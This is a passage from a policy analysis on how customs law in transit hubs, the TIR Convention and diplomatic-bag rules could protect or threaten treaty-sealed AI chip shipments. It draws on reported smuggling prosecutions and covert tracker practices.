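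The chips were still unlisted a year later, in July 2026, when Malaysia notified the measure to the World Trade Organization. The WTO's entry, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), describes it as licensing for "unlisted strategic goods". Malaysia justified the measure partly under Article XXI of GATT, the security exception that Russia relied on in its transit dispute with Ukraine. Malaysia would presumably use the same defence if another government complained that the rule obstructed freedom of transit.

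Under the narrow reading, chips on their way to a monitored data centre would need no notice. A cautious shipper would probably give 30 days' notice anyway, because the penalties are heavy and the ministry's announcement refers to all transits. That could help keep the crates closed, because officials would have a month to ask about the seals, the serial numbers and the receiver, and could settle doubts on paper before the aircraft landed. But more people would know exactly when $8 million of chips, at 2025 prices, was due at the airport.

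Malaysian officers have ample powers if doubts remain. The 2010 bill allowed them to stop, board and search any conveyance, and to recall one that had already left a Malaysian port. They could examine goods and seize them along with the package or container holding them. One clause was headed "No costs or damages arising from seizure to be recoverable". Ships in innocent passage were exempt from these searches.

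The ASEAN Regional Forum presentation *Case Study Malaysia STA 2010 Interagency Information Sharing and Risk Profiling* (2019) shows how an investigation under the Act can proceed. Officials assess the product, its use and its user. If they are concerned, a technical agency can assess and test the goods while the police investigate, and a committee then recommends whether to hold or release the container. Risk profiling covers transit as well as exports, and includes checking whether an item falls just below the controlled specifications. Testing a chip properly means taking it out of its packaging, so a container that officials release as lawful may already have had a serious break in custody.

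### Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates

Hong Kong requires licences to import or export goods on its strategic commodities list. It treats transshipment as an import followed by an export, so listed goods that change aircraft there need licences. Goods that stay on the same aircraft or ship need one only if they appear on a shorter list of especially sensitive items. Customs officers can search cargo and seize goods that lack a required licence. But Hong Kong does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, so a breach of US export rules alone does not give its officers a reason to stop a chip.

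In the United Arab Emirates, a federal law adopted in 2021 requires a permit for the transit and transshipment of goods subject to non-proliferation controls. As in Singapore and Hong Kong, whether a chip shipment needs a permit depends largely on whether the chip is on the control list.

In Hong Kong, a refuelling stop is simpler than a change of aircraft, but in Malaysia the two are largely the same. The same overnight stop can fall into different legal categories at airports a short flight apart, so a route planner for the verification body would have to check each hub's definitions as well as its record of opening crates.

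### What smugglers do with the same ports

In 2025, US prosecutors brought several cases that show how chips go missing. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes three of them. In each, the alleged smugglers told lies that only some kinds of inspection would have exposed.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over shipments by their California company, ALX Solutions. From October 2022 to July 2025, the pair allegedly sent advanced chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They named the forwarders, which ship goods for others, as the final users, and classified the chips as low-technology items. The company also failed an end-use check in Singapore, in which US officials try to confirm that the declared user has the goods.

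In a case announced that November, four people allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company with no real role in the chip industry, and created fake contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand. Nearly $4 million in payments came from China.

In the largest case, Operation Gatekeeper, which became public in December 2025, a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors say workers in US warehouses replaced the manufacturer's branding with an invented brand name and declared the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One defendant has pleaded guilty.

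A customs officer who opened a Gatekeeper box would have had a good chance of noticing that the adapters were AI processors. In the Janford Realtor case, the box would have held what the seller said it held, and the lie was about the customer. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could have unpacked every chip without learning that the contract in Thailand was fake. Opening the ALX shipments might have exposed the false classification but not the true destination.

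In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the group replaced equipment that had already gone to China with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only matched stickers to a list would have missed the swap.

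The deception took place at a site where servers were supposed to be in use, not at a port, but the verification body would face the same risk when it unpacked the crates in State B. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check whether equipment works, examine labels for tampering and verify the identity of everyone present.

### Trackers in the packaging

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China illegally. The story, carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain.

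The trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and the servers themselves. One source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing such devices, some about the size of a smartphone. The sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

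All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the practice apparently applied only to shipments under investigation. The practice still matters for sealed shipments, because a lawful tracker and a hostile implant can look the same to an inspector in State B, since both are undeclared electronics hidden in a server. An intact seal would not reveal a device that went in before the inspectors closed the crate. If the device went in later, the police might not want to explain the broken seal during an investigation.

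The verification body could fit its own trackers to the outside of each crate and declare them to every government on the route. But a secret tracker belonging to one party is a problem even when it is meant to enforce the rules, because the other party cannot confirm that it only reports a location.

### Must chips bound for China enter the United States?

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a legal route for shipping AI chips to China on which someone examines them along the way (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, runs US export controls on civilian goods with military uses.

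Previously, the bureau reviewed licences for these chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. The new rule lets it decide case by case for chips below two technical limits. A chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be under 21,000 (an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800). Its memory bandwidth must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

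The more favourable review covers only exports from the United States. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test the chips in US customs territory to confirm their technical capabilities. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, no owner based in China, and no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. The bureau can revoke a lab's qualification at any time, for any reason.

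If an exporter asks to send a chip made in Taiwan straight to China, the presumption of denial still applies, as the law firm Covington confirms in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An exporter that wants a realistic chance of a licence must therefore bring the chips into the United States first, although no clause directly orders this. Every chip in the consignment has to make the detour, but the lab may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip.

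A proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 percent tariff on the same kinds of chips when they enter the United States, with some exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster. The tariff on the eight crates would be about $2 million at 2025 H100 prices. Because of the tariff, this stop is better described as an import followed by an export than as customs transit. For the sender, though, it is still a compulsory stopover where a third party handles the goods.

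The government's publications do not make the purpose of the tests entirely clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release said that testing would verify a product's "performance and security". Under the rule, the lab is to confirm technical capabilities and functions, such as processing speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule does not define a security test. A Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder what else the lab could do with the chips. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

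Under a chip agreement, the damage a test does would depend on whether inspectors seal the crates before or after it. If inspectors seal the crates in Taiwan and a US lab then opens them, the lab breaks custody of at least the crates it samples. If the inspectors attend the test and seal the crates afterwards, the lab's speed measurements could help them check for dummy chips, but they would still need to account for the flight from Taiwan. Under the US rule, the lab's certificate goes to the exporter and then to the bureau. The rule gives a verification body no role at the lab, so an agreement would have to create one.

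Press reports in October 2025 described teams of China's own customs officers checking semiconductor shipments at major ports, after Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. In January 2026, just as Washington opened the new route, Chinese customs reportedly told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter. A shipment could therefore pass a US lab test and still be inspected or refused on arrival. These officers were looking for chips that their own government did not want, a motive that smuggling laws and export controls do not cover.

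### The conflict between catching smugglers and protecting seals

An AI chip agreement would need customs services to find chips that have left the monitored system without opening crates that are still inside it. The same officers would handle both kinds of crate, often in the same warehouse, and at first they would have only labels and paperwork to tell them apart.

Chips in transit still need physical checks, despite better technology. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to verify where chips are, who has them and what they do. They rate on-site inspections as high in effectiveness and document checks as low, partly because smugglers can forge documents. They also give a high rating to a method that measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers at known locations, because a distant chip cannot answer as fast as a near one. But a chip in a crate has no power or network connection,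 and they acknowledge that the method offers limited visibility during shipping and storage, the stages at which a transit state has access.

Officials who want to open every crate can cite Operation Gatekeeper, in which crates declared as adapters held something else. But a treaty-sealed crate would be openly declared as AI chips, so an officer who opened it and found AI chips would learn very little. In the ALX and Janford Realtor cases, the hard part was establishing who would really receive the chips. For a sealed shipment, the verification body would already be waiting at the data centre with a list of serial numbers.

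That reply is persuasive for the smuggling methods that prosecutors have described so far, but it is weaker once sealed passage exists, because smugglers would adapt. They now disguise chips as something else. If treaty seals kept officers from opening a crate, a forged seal would become the best disguise for chips, and for drugs or weapons too. The stickers in the Super Micro indictment suggest that some smugglers would try to forge one. Customs would then need a reliable way to check that a seal was genuine and that the verification body had sent the crate.

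Some measures could serve both aims. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 smuggling tactics across four stages, from purchase to transshipment. Its proposals include approved logistics companies, tags fitted at the point of sale and digital waybills that are harder to falsify. The logistics companies would have to report any consignment that did not arrive within a set time, so that officials could investigate quickly. None of these measures requires opening a crate that is on schedule. They would still depend on honest logistics companies, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly included insiders at a major manufacturer.

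Governments at the hubs have their own reasons to be cautious. In its July 2025 announcement, MITI urged companies in Malaysia to comply with their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties that one country imposes on foreign firms for their dealings with others. Washington might well blame Malaysia if Malaysian officers let a sealed crate through and the chips later turned up in an illegal cluster. If the officers opened the crate and found nothing wrong, the harm would fall on the verification body and the owner of the chips. Under current law, an official who is unsure about a crate therefore has little reason to leave it closed.

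## Do TIR customs seals keep a container closed across borders?

Under the TIR system for road freight, customs in the country of departure checks and seals the load, so officers further along the route normally check only the seal. TIR stands for Transports Internationaux Routiers, French for international road transport. A small group of European countries created the first version in 1949, and the present treaty, the TIR Convention of 1975, entered into force in 1978. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the treaty with official notes and comments in its *TIR Handbook* (2018). According to the handbook, officers often inspected the load at every border before TIR, and each country demanded its own financial security for the duties at risk.

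The TIR Convention is the closest thing in ordinary customs law to a commitment not to open a package, but it allows exceptions and protects customs seals, not treaty seals. Most of the Asian hubs where AI chips change aircraft have never joined it.

### How a TIR journey works

Before a lorry can take a container from State A through State T to State B under TIR, an approval authority must certify that the container is secure. The carrier also needs authorisation, which requires sound finances and no record of serious or repeated customs or tax offences. In 2018, the TIR database listed more than 33,700 authorised carriers.

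The carrier then obtains a TIR carnet, a booklet of vouchers that serves as the customs document in every country on the route and proves that a financial guarantee exists. Each carnet is valid for one journey. At the customs office of departure, officers compare the load with the list of goods in the carnet, check the condition of the container and fit a customs seal. They write the seal's number in the carnet and keep one voucher.

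When the lorry leaves State A, border officers check the seal, tear out another voucher and send it to the office of departure. If the two vouchers match and the border office has noted no problem, State A discharges the operation, meaning it accepts that the transit across its territory ended correctly. State T repeats the procedure with one voucher on entry and another on exit. At the destination, State B's customs removes the seal and takes charge of the goods.

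Officers in State T can rely on the seal only if the first check was sound, so UNECE wants the inspection at departure to be "stringent and complete". Before a chip shipment leaves the packaging plant, State A's customs may want to look inside the crates. The verification body should apply its treaty seals after that inspection, preferably with the customs officers still in the room.

The guarantee covers the risk that goods disappear in transit and someone sells them without paying duty. In each country, an association of carriers promises to pay the duties and taxes if customs cannot collect them from whoever is directly liable, up to a ceiling that rose to 100,000 euros per carnet in July 2016. The association covers foreign carriers as well as its own members, so customs always has a local body to claim from. The association can then recover the money through an international chain run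 by the International Road Transport Union (IRU) in Geneva and backed by insurers. The guarantee also covers goods hidden in the sealed compartment and left off the carnet. State T's treasury therefore risks much less by letting a container pass unopened.

### When officers may open the container anyway

The central rule is in Article 5, which the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 28 May 2009* (2009) reproduces with later amendments. Sealed goods "shall not as a general rule be subjected to examination" at customs offices en route, where a container enters or leaves a country. To prevent abuses, however, customs may examine the goods "in exceptional cases, and particularly when irregularity is suspected". The word "particularly" means that suspicion is the leading example of an exceptional case but is not required. Article 23 separately bars customs from requiring examinations en route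 "except in special cases".

Under an explanatory note to the exception, states keep the right to make spot checks, but these should be "very limited in number" because the controls at departure already protect the countries along the route. The note is part of the convention because it is in an annex. The handbook's comments are not binding, but they record what the convention's committees have agreed.

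Under one of those comments, a carrier's request for an examination counts as an exceptional case. A carrier that suspects something has gone wrong on the journey can ask customs to examine the goods at the carrier's expense, and customs should agree unless it considers the request unjustified. This could help a verification body whose escort noticed a damaged seal in State T, because the carrier could ask for an examination while the escort was present and few people had had access to the container.

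Neither Article 5 nor its note gives a number for "very limited" or defines how strong a suspicion must be. UNECE's account of normal practice mentions suspected fraud, faulty seals and signs that someone has tampered with the carnet. A state that wanted to see the chips could claim any of these. Other parties could take the matter to the TIR Executive Board, which supervises the system, or ultimately to arbitration, but China and India have opted out of arbitration. Article 5 still restrains customs more than the Revised Kyoto Convention does, since the latter lets customs set aside a foreign seal whenever it decides to examine the goods.

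Article 47 is a broader exception because it preserves national restrictions and controls based on public morality, public security, hygiene, public health, and animal or plant disease. According to a comment on the article, states should keep such controls to a minimum, use them only where circumstances or real risks justify them, and not use the article as a pretext for extra customs requirements. But if State T's law treats advanced chips as a matter of public security, its security service could order a search without relying on Article 5.

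Permit rules also apply to goods moving under TIR. The British government's guidance, *Transport Internationaux Routiers (TIR)*, says that goods under a carnet face the same prohibitions and restrictions as other imports and exports. A rule like Malaysia's notice requirement for AI chips would therefore apply even to a container with a TIR seal.

Article 5 also covers only customs offices en route. Customs officers in State B, the receiving state, can examine the goods on arrival under their ordinary powers, so an AI agreement would have to restrain those officers directly.

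### Containers built to show tampering

A customs seal on a badly built container proves little, for the same reason that IAEA inspectors examine the whole container and not just its seal. Annex 2 of the convention therefore sets construction standards for road vehicles, and Annex 7 does so for containers. The British guidance summarises what both have to achieve:

- Once customs has sealed the container, nobody can add or remove goods without breaking the seal or leaving visible traces.
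- Officers can fit a seal simply and effectively.
- The container has no concealed spaces where someone could hide goods.
- Officers can readily inspect every space capable of holding goods.

A verification body could adopt the first requirement unchanged. The last two exist to help officers who open the door, and they might rule out some designs the verification body would like. For example, a double wall with a tamper sensor between the layers could look like a concealed space to a customs examiner. It would be safer to mount any sensors where officers can see them and to declare them in the paperwork.

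The convention is much less strict about the seal. It sets no technical standard, and UNECE only refers customs services to World Customs Organization guidance. In Britain, the minimum check is that the seal shows no visible tampering and its number matches the carnet, so a good forgery could pass. UNECE warns that fraudsters may use false customs stamps and seals to make a load look inspected by the office of departure, and it relies on the exit office in the same country to catch them. A verification body should therefore rely on its own uniquely marked treaty seals for evidence and treat the customs seal as a legal safeguard.

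The seals could also go on different layers, with the customs seal on the container door and treaty seals on the eight crates inside. An officer in State T could then cut the door seal, count the crates, compare their labels with the carnet and close the door again without breaking the treaty seals or losing continuity of knowledge. Custody would break only if the officer opened a crate.

Article 22 requires customs offices en route to accept other parties' intact customs seals, except when the offices examine the goods under Article 5. They may also add their own seals. An accepted foreign seal has the same legal protection as a national one, so someone who broke it unlawfully in State T would face the penalties for breaking State T's own seals. Article 22 does not cover a treaty seal, because it is not a customs seal.

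Article 19 may offer a way round the problem, because it allows "duly authorized persons" to fit customs seals under the responsibility of customs in the country of departure. State A could perhaps authorise the verification body's inspectors to fit a seal that also counted as State A's customs seal. The wording seems to permit this, though State A's customs service might dislike giving an outside organisation that authority.

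### What the carnet records after an opening

Officers who examine the load en route must record the new seals in the carnet (Articles 24 and 35), along with details of the controls they carried out (Article 24). They make these entries on the vouchers for their own country, the matching counterfoils and all the vouchers left in the carnet, so every later customs office can see that someone opened the container. If officers take samples, they must note full details on the list of goods. The carnet eventually goes back to the carrier, so the sender can also find out about the opening.

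If an accident breaks a seal or forces the driver to move the load to another vehicle, the driver asks any available local authority to complete a certified report, a form at the back of the carnet. British officers check the load against the list of goods, reseal the container and complete the report. If they cannot check the load, they write "Not examined en route", and the office of destination checks the contents.

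When nobody knows where a seal was broken, Article 37 treats the irregularity as having happened in the country that discovers it. This settles which country's customs can claim the tax, but it would not help an inspector in State B find out which airport warehouse to investigate.

Suppose State T's officers open the fifth crate, look at the chips, and reseal the crate and the container. They write the new seal number in the carnet and note that they examined the goods. State B's customs can then treat the shipment as secure again, because customs officers of another party to the TIR Convention were responsible for the goods throughout.

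Resealing the crate after an inspection does not restore continuity of knowledge. The carnet entries would help little, because Article 24 does not require the officers to record how long the crate was open, who was present, or whether anyone photographed the boards or connected a device to them.

### Could the eight crates travel under a carnet?

The route to State B can qualify for TIR even though it is mostly by air. Article 2 requires only that some part of the journey be by road and sets no minimum. The British guidance confirms that approved containers may also travel by air, rail or sea. The lorry trips from the plant to the airport in State A, and from the airport to the data centre in State B, would meet the road requirement.

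A more awkward condition is that the goods must travel "without intermediate reloading". A sealed container can move from a lorry to one aircraft and then another, but cargo handlers in State T are not allowed to take the crates out and stack them on a new pallet. The sender would need either an approved container that fits both aircraft or crates that are each approved as containers. The convention requires a container to be strong enough for repeated use, easy to load and unload, and at least one cubic metre inside. Several containers on one lorry can share a carnet.

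For the TIR procedure to continue during the flights, State T's customs must also be able to process a carnet at the airport. If it cannot, or if a simpler procedure is available, the carrier may ask to suspend the TIR transport for the air leg and resume it afterwards. The suspension is automatic in a country outside the convention. State B's customs must accept the carnet again if the seals are intact, and may accept it with a certified report if they are not.

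Article 5 does not protect the container while TIR is suspended. For a typical air shipment, the rule could therefore apply during the two lorry rides, which are in states that have already joined the AI agreement, but not during the night in State T's warehouse.

The guarantee would also cover only a small part of the tax on such valuable goods. If State T charged a 20 percent import tax on the $8 million of chips, the tax at risk would be $1.6 million, many times the 100,000-euro ceiling for a carnet. UNECE lists the amount of duty and tax at risk among the factors that customs should weigh before ordering an escort, along with the origin of the goods, their route and the carrier's reputation. Customs would therefore probably pay closer attention to a container of AI chips than to one of low-value goods.

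### Which chip hubs have joined?

The United Nations treaty register, *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods*, lists 79 parties, including the European Union. Brazil, the most recent, acceded on 30 January 2026, and the convention entered into force there on 30 July, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods*. Membership is broad in Europe, Central Asia and the Middle East but has large gaps along the routes that AI chips take.

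| Place | Part in the chip trade | Party to the TIR Convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most advanced AI chips | No |
| South Korea | Makes high-bandwidth memory | Yes, since 1982 |
| Singapore | Transshipment hub | No |
| Malaysia | Transshipment hub | No |
| Hong Kong | Transshipment hub | No, because China's accession excludes it |
| United Arab Emirates | Transshipment hub | Yes, since 2007 |
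| Mexico | Assembles servers | No |
| United States | Assembles servers and tests some chips bound for China | Yes, since 1981 |
| Mainland China | Large market for chips | Yes, since 2016 |

Taiwan's absence from the TIR Convention matters most, because a TIR transport has to begin at a customs office in a member country, so chips cannot leave Taiwan under a carnet. A carrier could open a carnet at a later stop in a member country, but the seal applied there would provide no evidence about the journey from the factory to that stop. Taiwan is unlikely to join soon, because the convention is open mainly to members of the United Nations and its agencies.

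A country can be on the list without its airports using TIR. In 2018, the system operated in only 60 of the then 73 parties. UNECE treats a country without an approved guaranteeing association like a non-party for the purposes of a journey. UNECE's table of carnets issued through national associations from 2007 to 2017 has no entry for the United States or South Korea. The United Arab Emirates received its first 50 carnets in 2017, when Turkey received 200,000. Of the four transshipment hubs in the table above, only the Emirates could therefore have offered TIR protection in principle, and its customs service had very little experience with the system then.

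### What electronic TIR changes

In 2021, a new annex to the convention created a legal basis for eTIR, in which customs services exchange data electronically without a paper carnet. Turkey and Iran had completed a pilot in February 2017. A carrier can now use either the paper or the electronic form where the countries on the route support it.

Article 5, the rule on opening containers, has the same wording in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Consolidated Text of the Customs Convention* (1983) and the European Union's text of June 2022. But eTIR could let customs offices learn of an opening sooner. If State T's officers opened the container at midnight and recorded it in eTIR, customs in State A and State B could know before the next flight left. With a paper carnet, they might learn of it only when the booklet arrived.

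The verification body would not automatically receive eTIR entries, because eTIR connects customs services with one another. An AI agreement could require its parties to share the entries with the body.

### Which parts could a chip agreement borrow?

Mutual acceptance of seals is the most obvious candidate. State T would check a treaty seal against a register, note its number and let the crate continue, as it does with a foreign customs seal under TIR. Officers accept foreign seals partly because another customs service has inspected the load, so they would probably trust treaty seals more if customs in State A had helped with the count at the packaging plant.

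Officers would have to record openings in more detail than they do under TIR, where they write down what their colleagues at the next border need to know. Before anyone installed the chips, a verification body would also need to know when the crate was opened and closed, the names of everyone present and what they handled. This record would narrow the recheck and make it easier to spot a state whose officers opened crates unusually often, though it would not undo the break in custody.

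The TIR guarantee is worth copying because it gives State T a reason to leave containers sealed, but unpaid tax is only a small part of the risk AI chips pose to it. A useful guarantee would have to protect State T from blame or sanctions if smuggled chips got through under a forged treaty seal, as long as its officers had checked the seal properly. The TIR guarantee also pays only customs, when goods go missing, so a useful version would have to compensate owners whose chips sit idle because customs opened the crate without good reason.

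## Could chips travel with the protection of a diplomatic bag?

Under the TIR Convention, customs officers should normally leave a sealed load closed. Diplomatic law gives stronger protection to a diplomatic bag, which is one or more packages in which a government and its embassies send each other documents and equipment. The bag is inviolable, meaning officials may not open, search or detain it. This is about as much protection as a verification body could want for chip shipments. But commercial chips almost certainly don't qualify, and governments have abused the bag often enough that transit states would resist extending its protection to chips. The weaker rule for bags sent to and from consulates looks like a better model.

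### What Articles 27 and 40 protect

The protection comes from Article 27(3) of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961), which reads, "The diplomatic bag shall not be opened or detained." Under Article 27(4), the packages must carry visible external marks that identify them as a diplomatic bag, and they may contain only diplomatic documents or articles intended for official use. Officers cannot enforce the limit on contents because they would have to look inside. Denza (2021), in *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*, explains that the drafters deliberately put the two paragraphs in that order so that nobody could argue that a bag loses its protection when its contents break the rules.

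The ban on detention would matter to a verification body almost as much as the ban on opening. The International Law Commission (1989), a UN body of lawyers who draft treaties, pointed out that a detained bag is under the authorities' direct control, which can raise suspicion that they have examined it. An inspector in State B would have the same worry about a crate that had spent an unexplained night in State T's customs warehouse, even if its seal looked intact.

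Article 40 requires any third state that a bag crosses to grant it the same inviolability as the receiving state must, even if an emergency brought the bag there. If the eight crates for State B were a diplomatic bag, State T could not open them during the planned change of aircraft, and neither could a country where the aircraft had to land with engine trouble. Officers can search ordinary freight in both situations.

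A diplomatic bag can travel without a diplomat. The sender may entrust it to the captain of a commercial aircraft, who carries an official document stating the number of packages. Someone from the embassy may then collect it directly from the captain. According to the International Law Commission, governments were sending heavy bags as ordinary cargo long before 1961.

The convention sets no maximum size either. *Diplomatic couriers and diplomatic bags*, guidance from Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO), confirms that bags have no size or weight limit and may hold large items of equipment. Some pairs of countries have agreed their own limits. Yankov (1984), in *Fifth report on the status of the diplomatic courier*, cites a 1946 agreement between Britain and Mexico that capped each bag at 30 kilograms, which would exclude a rack of AI servers.

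The Soviet Union once declared a sealed nine-ton lorry to be a diplomatic bag. *"Opening" Pandora's Box* (Nelson, 1988) recounts that Swiss officials refused to recognise it, and the lorry went home through West Germany. The Germans also refused, because the lorry could move under its own power. At the Soviet embassy in Bonn, more than 200 crates were unloaded, and each was stamped as a separate bag. A shipping container has no engine, so it would presumably pass the German test, but it would exceed the 450 pounds (about 204 kilograms) that the Swiss thought should be the limit for a bag.

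### Challenge and return

The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations covers the bags that consulates use. Article 35 sets the same ban on opening or detaining them, with one exception. If the authorities have serious reason to believe that a consular bag contains something it should not, they may ask a representative of the sending state to open it in front of them. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back to where it came from. This procedure, known as challenge and return, lets a state keep out a package it suspects without giving it the power to force the package open.

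According to Nelson, the same practice applied to diplomatic bags before 1961. At the conference that adopted the diplomatic convention, Ghana's proposal to let the sender withdraw a suspect bag unopened lost by 43 votes to 8. A stronger amendment, which would have let the receiving state require the withdrawal, lost by 37 to 22. The Soviet delegate, Grigory Tunkin, warned that a state could use such a power to block communications for "genuine or invented motives".

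Some governments kept the older practice anyway, challenging a suspect bag and letting the embassy choose between a supervised opening and a return. Kuwait reserved the right to do this when it joined the convention in 1969, and Libya, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Yemen later made similar reservations. Bahrain went further and reserved the right to open a suspect bag, and 16 states objected. Britain made no reservation, but the FCDO describes challenge and return as its practice when there is serious reason to believe a bag contains prohibited items. The United Arab Emirates, now a hub for AI chips, told the United Nations in the 1980s that it gave embassies the same choice.

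Both outcomes are bad for a diplomat, because a returned bag delivers its message late and an opened one may expose secrets. A crate of chips that returns to State A with its treaty seal intact is delayed, but continuity of knowledge is preserved, so the sender can try another route without a recount. State T also gets most of what it needs, because a crate it distrusts leaves its territory. If the sender agrees to have the crate opened, this could be done jointly with the verification body.

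Article 35 would need changes before it could work for chips. It sets no limit on how long officers may hold a bag while they wait for an answer, and it doesn't specify who pays for the return. Officers may challenge a consular bag if they think it contains something other than official papers and articles, but a treaty-sealed crate would openly contain commercial chips. For chips, officers would instead need to suspect that the crate held something undeclared or that the treaty seal was false.

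Tunkin's warning also applies to chips. State T could close the route by challenging every crate, without cutting any seals. A smuggler whose crate was challenged would get the goods back. If a Security Council resolution required State T to inspect the cargo, sending it away unopened would probably not be enough.

Governments also have little experience with the rule in its original setting. In its comments for the International Law Commission's *Status of the diplomatic courier and the diplomatic bag* (1988), Australia said it knew of no government that used consular bags, since consulates may use diplomatic ones. The practice of states such as Britain is therefore better evidence than Article 35 itself that challenge and return can work.

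### Does an X-ray count as opening?

The convention does not mention scanning, which its drafters did not foresee. Just Security's *What's in a Bag?* quotes the United States' argument that X-raying a bag is the "modern-day electronic equivalent of 'opening' a pouch". Canada takes a similar view, and Australia has formally objected to another government's plan to X-ray bags. These governments mainly fear that a good enough machine could read the documents inside, because printing ink contains metal. A scan might also reveal how a government's cipher equipment works.

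Austria told embassies that it could screen bags electronically because the convention ruled out only a search by hand. By 1984 it screened them only when a foreign airline asked, but four years later it still defended its right to screen and suggested notifying the embassy so that a representative could attend. Italy and the Netherlands also accepted scanning, provided official correspondence stayed confidential. The article in Just Security similarly argues that a superficial scan that reveals only obvious abuse is lawful, because the ban on opening bags exists to protect communications.

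A shipper could not assume that a transit state would leave a diplomatic bag unscanned. Denza considers it largely settled that bags may not be scanned, but the survey in Just Security suggests otherwise. Of 55 countries, 28 had a policy of not scanning diplomatic bags, 21 scanned all of them and six had more flexible arrangements. The underlying data are unpublished, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

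British practice is not entirely consistent. The FCDO holds that the authorities should not scan bags, but *Diplomatic bags*, an instruction to customs officers, allows an exception when there are "very strong grounds for suspecting abuse". An airline may refuse to carry an unscanned bag, and the sending state can then agree to a scan or look for another carrier. Governments accept electronic checks more readily when a bag is leaving a country, because an explosive could bring down the aircraft.

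The case against scanning is much weaker for new chips than for diplomatic mail, because new chips carry no correspondence. A coarse image showing 32 processors in their trays would reveal little that was not in the shipping papers. A very detailed image might help someone copy the treaty seal or study the hardware, so a chip agreement would have to limit the scan's resolution and the use of the images. Even the 1989 draft articles on diplomatic bags, which prohibited electronic examination, did not rule out sniffer dogs or checks of the outside of a bag.

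### Why the 1989 draft articles never became a treaty

The UN General Assembly asked for new rules on couriers and bags in 1976. In 1980 the International Law Commission appointed Alexander Yankov of Bulgaria to lead the work, and he wanted all official bags to have the same high level of protection. The Commission completed its draft in 1989. Article 28 declared the diplomatic bag "inviolable wherever it may be" and exempted it from examination by electronic or other technical devices. Consular bags remained subject to challenge and return, because members could not agree on whether to extend that rule to diplomatic bags or remove it.

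The Commission recommended an international conference to turn the draft into a treaty, but governments never held one. Few states supported a convention in the General Assembly's legal committee, the talks deadlocked in 1992, and the Assembly dropped the subject in 1995. Denza blames the attempt to make the rules uniform. Western governments thought that the existing treaties already balanced secrecy against abuse and that bags with less sensitive contents needed less protection. Just Security's article puts more weight on the dispute over how far inviolability should go.

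Both explanations make a universal treaty granting chips full inviolability look unlikely. Governments that would not raise the protection of consular mail would be even less likely to do so for crates that belong to companies. An agreement among the few states along a shipping route would be easier. The Commission saw no obstacle to such agreements for bags, and its commentary says that two states could agree to treat consular bags as diplomatic ones, or to let each other examine bags electronically.

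The draft also contains a rule that would suit chip shipments well. Under Article 30, if an accident or illness prevents a courier or captain from keeping custody of a bag, the transit state must inform the sending state and protect the bag until the sender recovers it. A verification body has no such guarantee under ordinary customs law. If the haulier carrying the crates crashed in State T, a call from the police within the hour would be very useful to the inspectors.

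### What happened to real bags

In July 1984, kidnappers drugged Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister living in London, and put him in a crate at Stansted Airport, where a Nigerian government aircraft was waiting. A second crate held two of the kidnappers. According to Nelson, customs officers noticed a medicinal smell from Dikko's crate. They decided that the crate was not a diplomatic bag, because it lacked official seals, so they opened it and found him alive.

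The officers in the Dikko case never had to override a valid diplomatic bag, although the case is often cited as an abuse of one. If the kidnappers had sealed and labelled the crate properly, Britain would have had to choose between saving Dikko's life and following the wording of Article 27. In 1985 the government announced that it would open a bag if there was good evidence that the contents might endanger national security or people's safety, and that it would rely on self-defence or the duty to protect life as justification. A transit state could try to use the national security argument to justify opening a bag that contained AI chips, especially if it thought that a rival's armed forces would receive them.

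Britain had been more cautious three months before the Dikko case. In April 1984, someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman. British officials believed that the gun later left the country in a diplomatic bag, but officers neither searched nor scanned the mission's bags when its staff departed. Nelson reports that the foreign ministry's legal adviser called this a political decision. Libya had reserved the right to search bags, so Britain risked having its own searched in return. The same fear protects most diplomatic bags, because nearly every government both sends and receives them. It would protect chips much less, because a hub like State T may ship hardly any treaty-sealed crates of its own and so would have little to fear from retaliation in kind.

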